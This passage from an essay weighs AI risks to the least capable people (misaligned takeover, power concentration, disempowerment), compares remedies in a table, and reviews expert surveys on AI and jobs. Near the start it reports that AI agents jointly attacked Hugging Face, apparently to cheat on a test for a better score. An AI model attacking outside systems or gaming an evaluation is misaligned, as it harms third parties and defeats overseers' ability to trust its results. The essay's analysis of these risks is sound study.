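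Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI gave the investigators access to records on its premises. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read much of them, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. The exact numbers may therefore be a little off, but there is no doubt that the attack happened.

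These agents were apparently trying to get a good score, and Hugging Face happened to have information that might help. This differs from the usual picture of coercion, in which someone wants the victim's money, land or obedience. Poor people could suffer in the same way if agents disrupted a benefits office or a hospital while pursuing some unrelated goal. The people affected would have no one to bargain with, and offering to work harder or pay more tax would not help.

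The Hugging Face attack is much weaker evidence of a coming takeover. The agents cooperated on a large scale, but to cheat on a test rather than to gain lasting control over people. The victim was also a company with technical staff, so the incident didn't show that the least capable people are especially vulnerable. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and stressed that this was a personal view.

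### What each remedy would prevent

Protecting the least capable people would be central in a practical sense if it also prevented most of the other harms. The table gives rough judgements of how much four measures would help. Its last column covers both the intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment.

| Measure | Takeover by misaligned AI | Seizure of power by a few | People no longer needed |
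|---|---|---|---|
| **AI that reliably obeys whoever runs it** | Would largely prevent it | Could make it easier | Would not prevent it |
| **No small group controls the strongest AI** | Uncertain | Would largely prevent it | Would help somewhat |
| **Secure income or property for everyone** | Would do very little | Would help until the new rulers cancelled it | Would keep people fed, though not in charge |
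| **Nobody builds superintelligence** | Would largely prevent it | Would make it harder | Would help, but weaker AI could still replace much work |

Much AI safety research aims to make AI obedient, but obedient AI would do the least for people whom nobody needs. Drago argues that it would simply make a very powerful technology reliable for the governments and companies with the least reason to look after others. Kulveit and colleagues also think that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

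A guaranteed income would help the least capable most directly, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it could replace dependence on the market with dependence on the government. The government would no longer rely on its citizens' taxes and could threaten to stop the payments.

Some measures help against more than one danger. Independent auditors could examine AI systems for hidden loyalties and misaligned goals, which would make it harder for either a company or an AI system to seize power. Other measures involve a trade-off. Closer government supervision might stop a company from taking over but make a takeover easier for officials.

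Preventing the concentration of power could increase other dangers. A single AI developer would have no competitors to race against, so it could spend more time on safety. Fewer people would also have access to AI that could help them make biological weapons. But the struggle to become that developer might make everyone more reckless. 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear which effect would be larger.

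Giving the weakest people a secure income would prevent few of the other harms from advanced AI. Preserving ordinary people's power to vote, strike and refuse orders would prevent more, because anyone who wants to seize a country has to overcome that power. The case for calling this the central risk is therefore stronger if the risk is losing power in general, not only resources. Neither a secure income nor this power would offer much protection against a superintelligence that could defeat everyone at once.

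### What experts expect

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. It asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-one percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI worsening inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals. The figure was 73 percent for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and 86 percent for false information, such as faked videos.

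The researchers' median estimate was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording covers both a takeover that kills everyone and a slow loss of control that leaves people alive, so we can't tell from the answers which one the researchers thought more likely. For rulers and inequality, the researchers reported how concerned they were, which depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.

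The wording of the question also changes the answers a lot. 80,000 Hours notes that researchers in this survey gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to do all human tasks by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about automating all occupations. Since an occupation is largely a collection of tasks, the 69-year gap suggests that many of the answers were not very settled.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for more specific forecasts about the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents chose among three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming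 jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans in most mental and physical tasks.

On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of about 39, 47 and 14 percent. Karger and colleagues told respondents to judge what AI could do, even if laws or habits kept businesses from using it. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62 percent now. AI would cause roughly half of the drop, or about 10 million lost jobs. That is a serious loss, but most of today's workers would remain in the labour force.

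Economists also expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80 percent of American wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, a share last reached in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. But in that scenario the economy would be about 25 percent larger than in the economists' overall forecast. If total wealth were also 25 percent larger, the share held by other households could fall from 25 percent to 20 percent without reducing the amount they own. The forecast also doesn't cover how the remaining wealth would be divided, so the very poorest could lose everything without changing the figure for the top tenth.

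The experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. About 72 percent of the economists supported retraining workers, but only 37 percent supported a universal basic income, compared with 48 percent of the public. Retraining depends on there being other jobs to do, so economists' support for it is weak evidence of what they would recommend if there were none, or for someone who can't work at all.

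The sample is another reason for caution. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 121 took part, or about one in forty. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two were from the especially well-known group. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to the main results. But some people may have been willing to spend about eight hours on the survey because they were interested in AI, and weighting can't correct for that.

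Experts also disagree about jobs, and an average of their views would hide this. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, sorts published views into three groups. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of office work within about ten years, the "patient" think its effects will take several decades or longer, and the "excited" think it will create more work than it removes. The groups disagree about how fast AI will improve and spread, and about how many new jobs will follow. Tawil did not poll experts, so the paper doesn't show how many hold each view.

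Each group can point to evidence. In one set of professional tasks that Tawil describes, expert judges rated the work of an AI model released in March 2026 as at least as good as a human's in 83 percent of cases. In a test of freelance projects that take a person several days, the best system that month met the human standard in about 4 percent. Newer systems have come out since, but the difference between these results helps explain how informed people could expect such different things from the same technology.

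If advanced AI arrives slowly, as the patient group expects, people will keep the leverage they get from work for longer, and the claim becomes less likely to come true in the next ten years. The rival accounts would also become less urgent, since most of them depend on AI that can replace people. But a government can use less advanced AI to watch its opponents or demand payment for debts people don't owe, so some harm to the weakest could come well before any of the larger disasters.

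None of these surveys included a question comparing the four accounts directly. 80,000 Hours ranks takeover by misaligned AI above the concentration of power in human hands, but its ranking also reflects how many people already work on each problem and how easily more work could help. The accounts also overlap. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an AI takeover kills everyone and a separate 10 percent chance that only the weakest lose what they need. The weakest then have a 15 percent chance of being harmed, and everyone else has a 5 percent chance. Harm to the weakest is the more likely outcome, but a third of its probability comes from a takeover that no policy aimed at poor people would prevent.

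Expert opinion is weak evidence about an event without precedent, even when the experts agree. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, where later events showed who was right, and no one has such a record on what happens after machines replace most workers. Economists know a lot about growth, but every economy they have studied depended on human labour. AI researchers know more about how their systems work than about how a government would treat citizens it didn't need.
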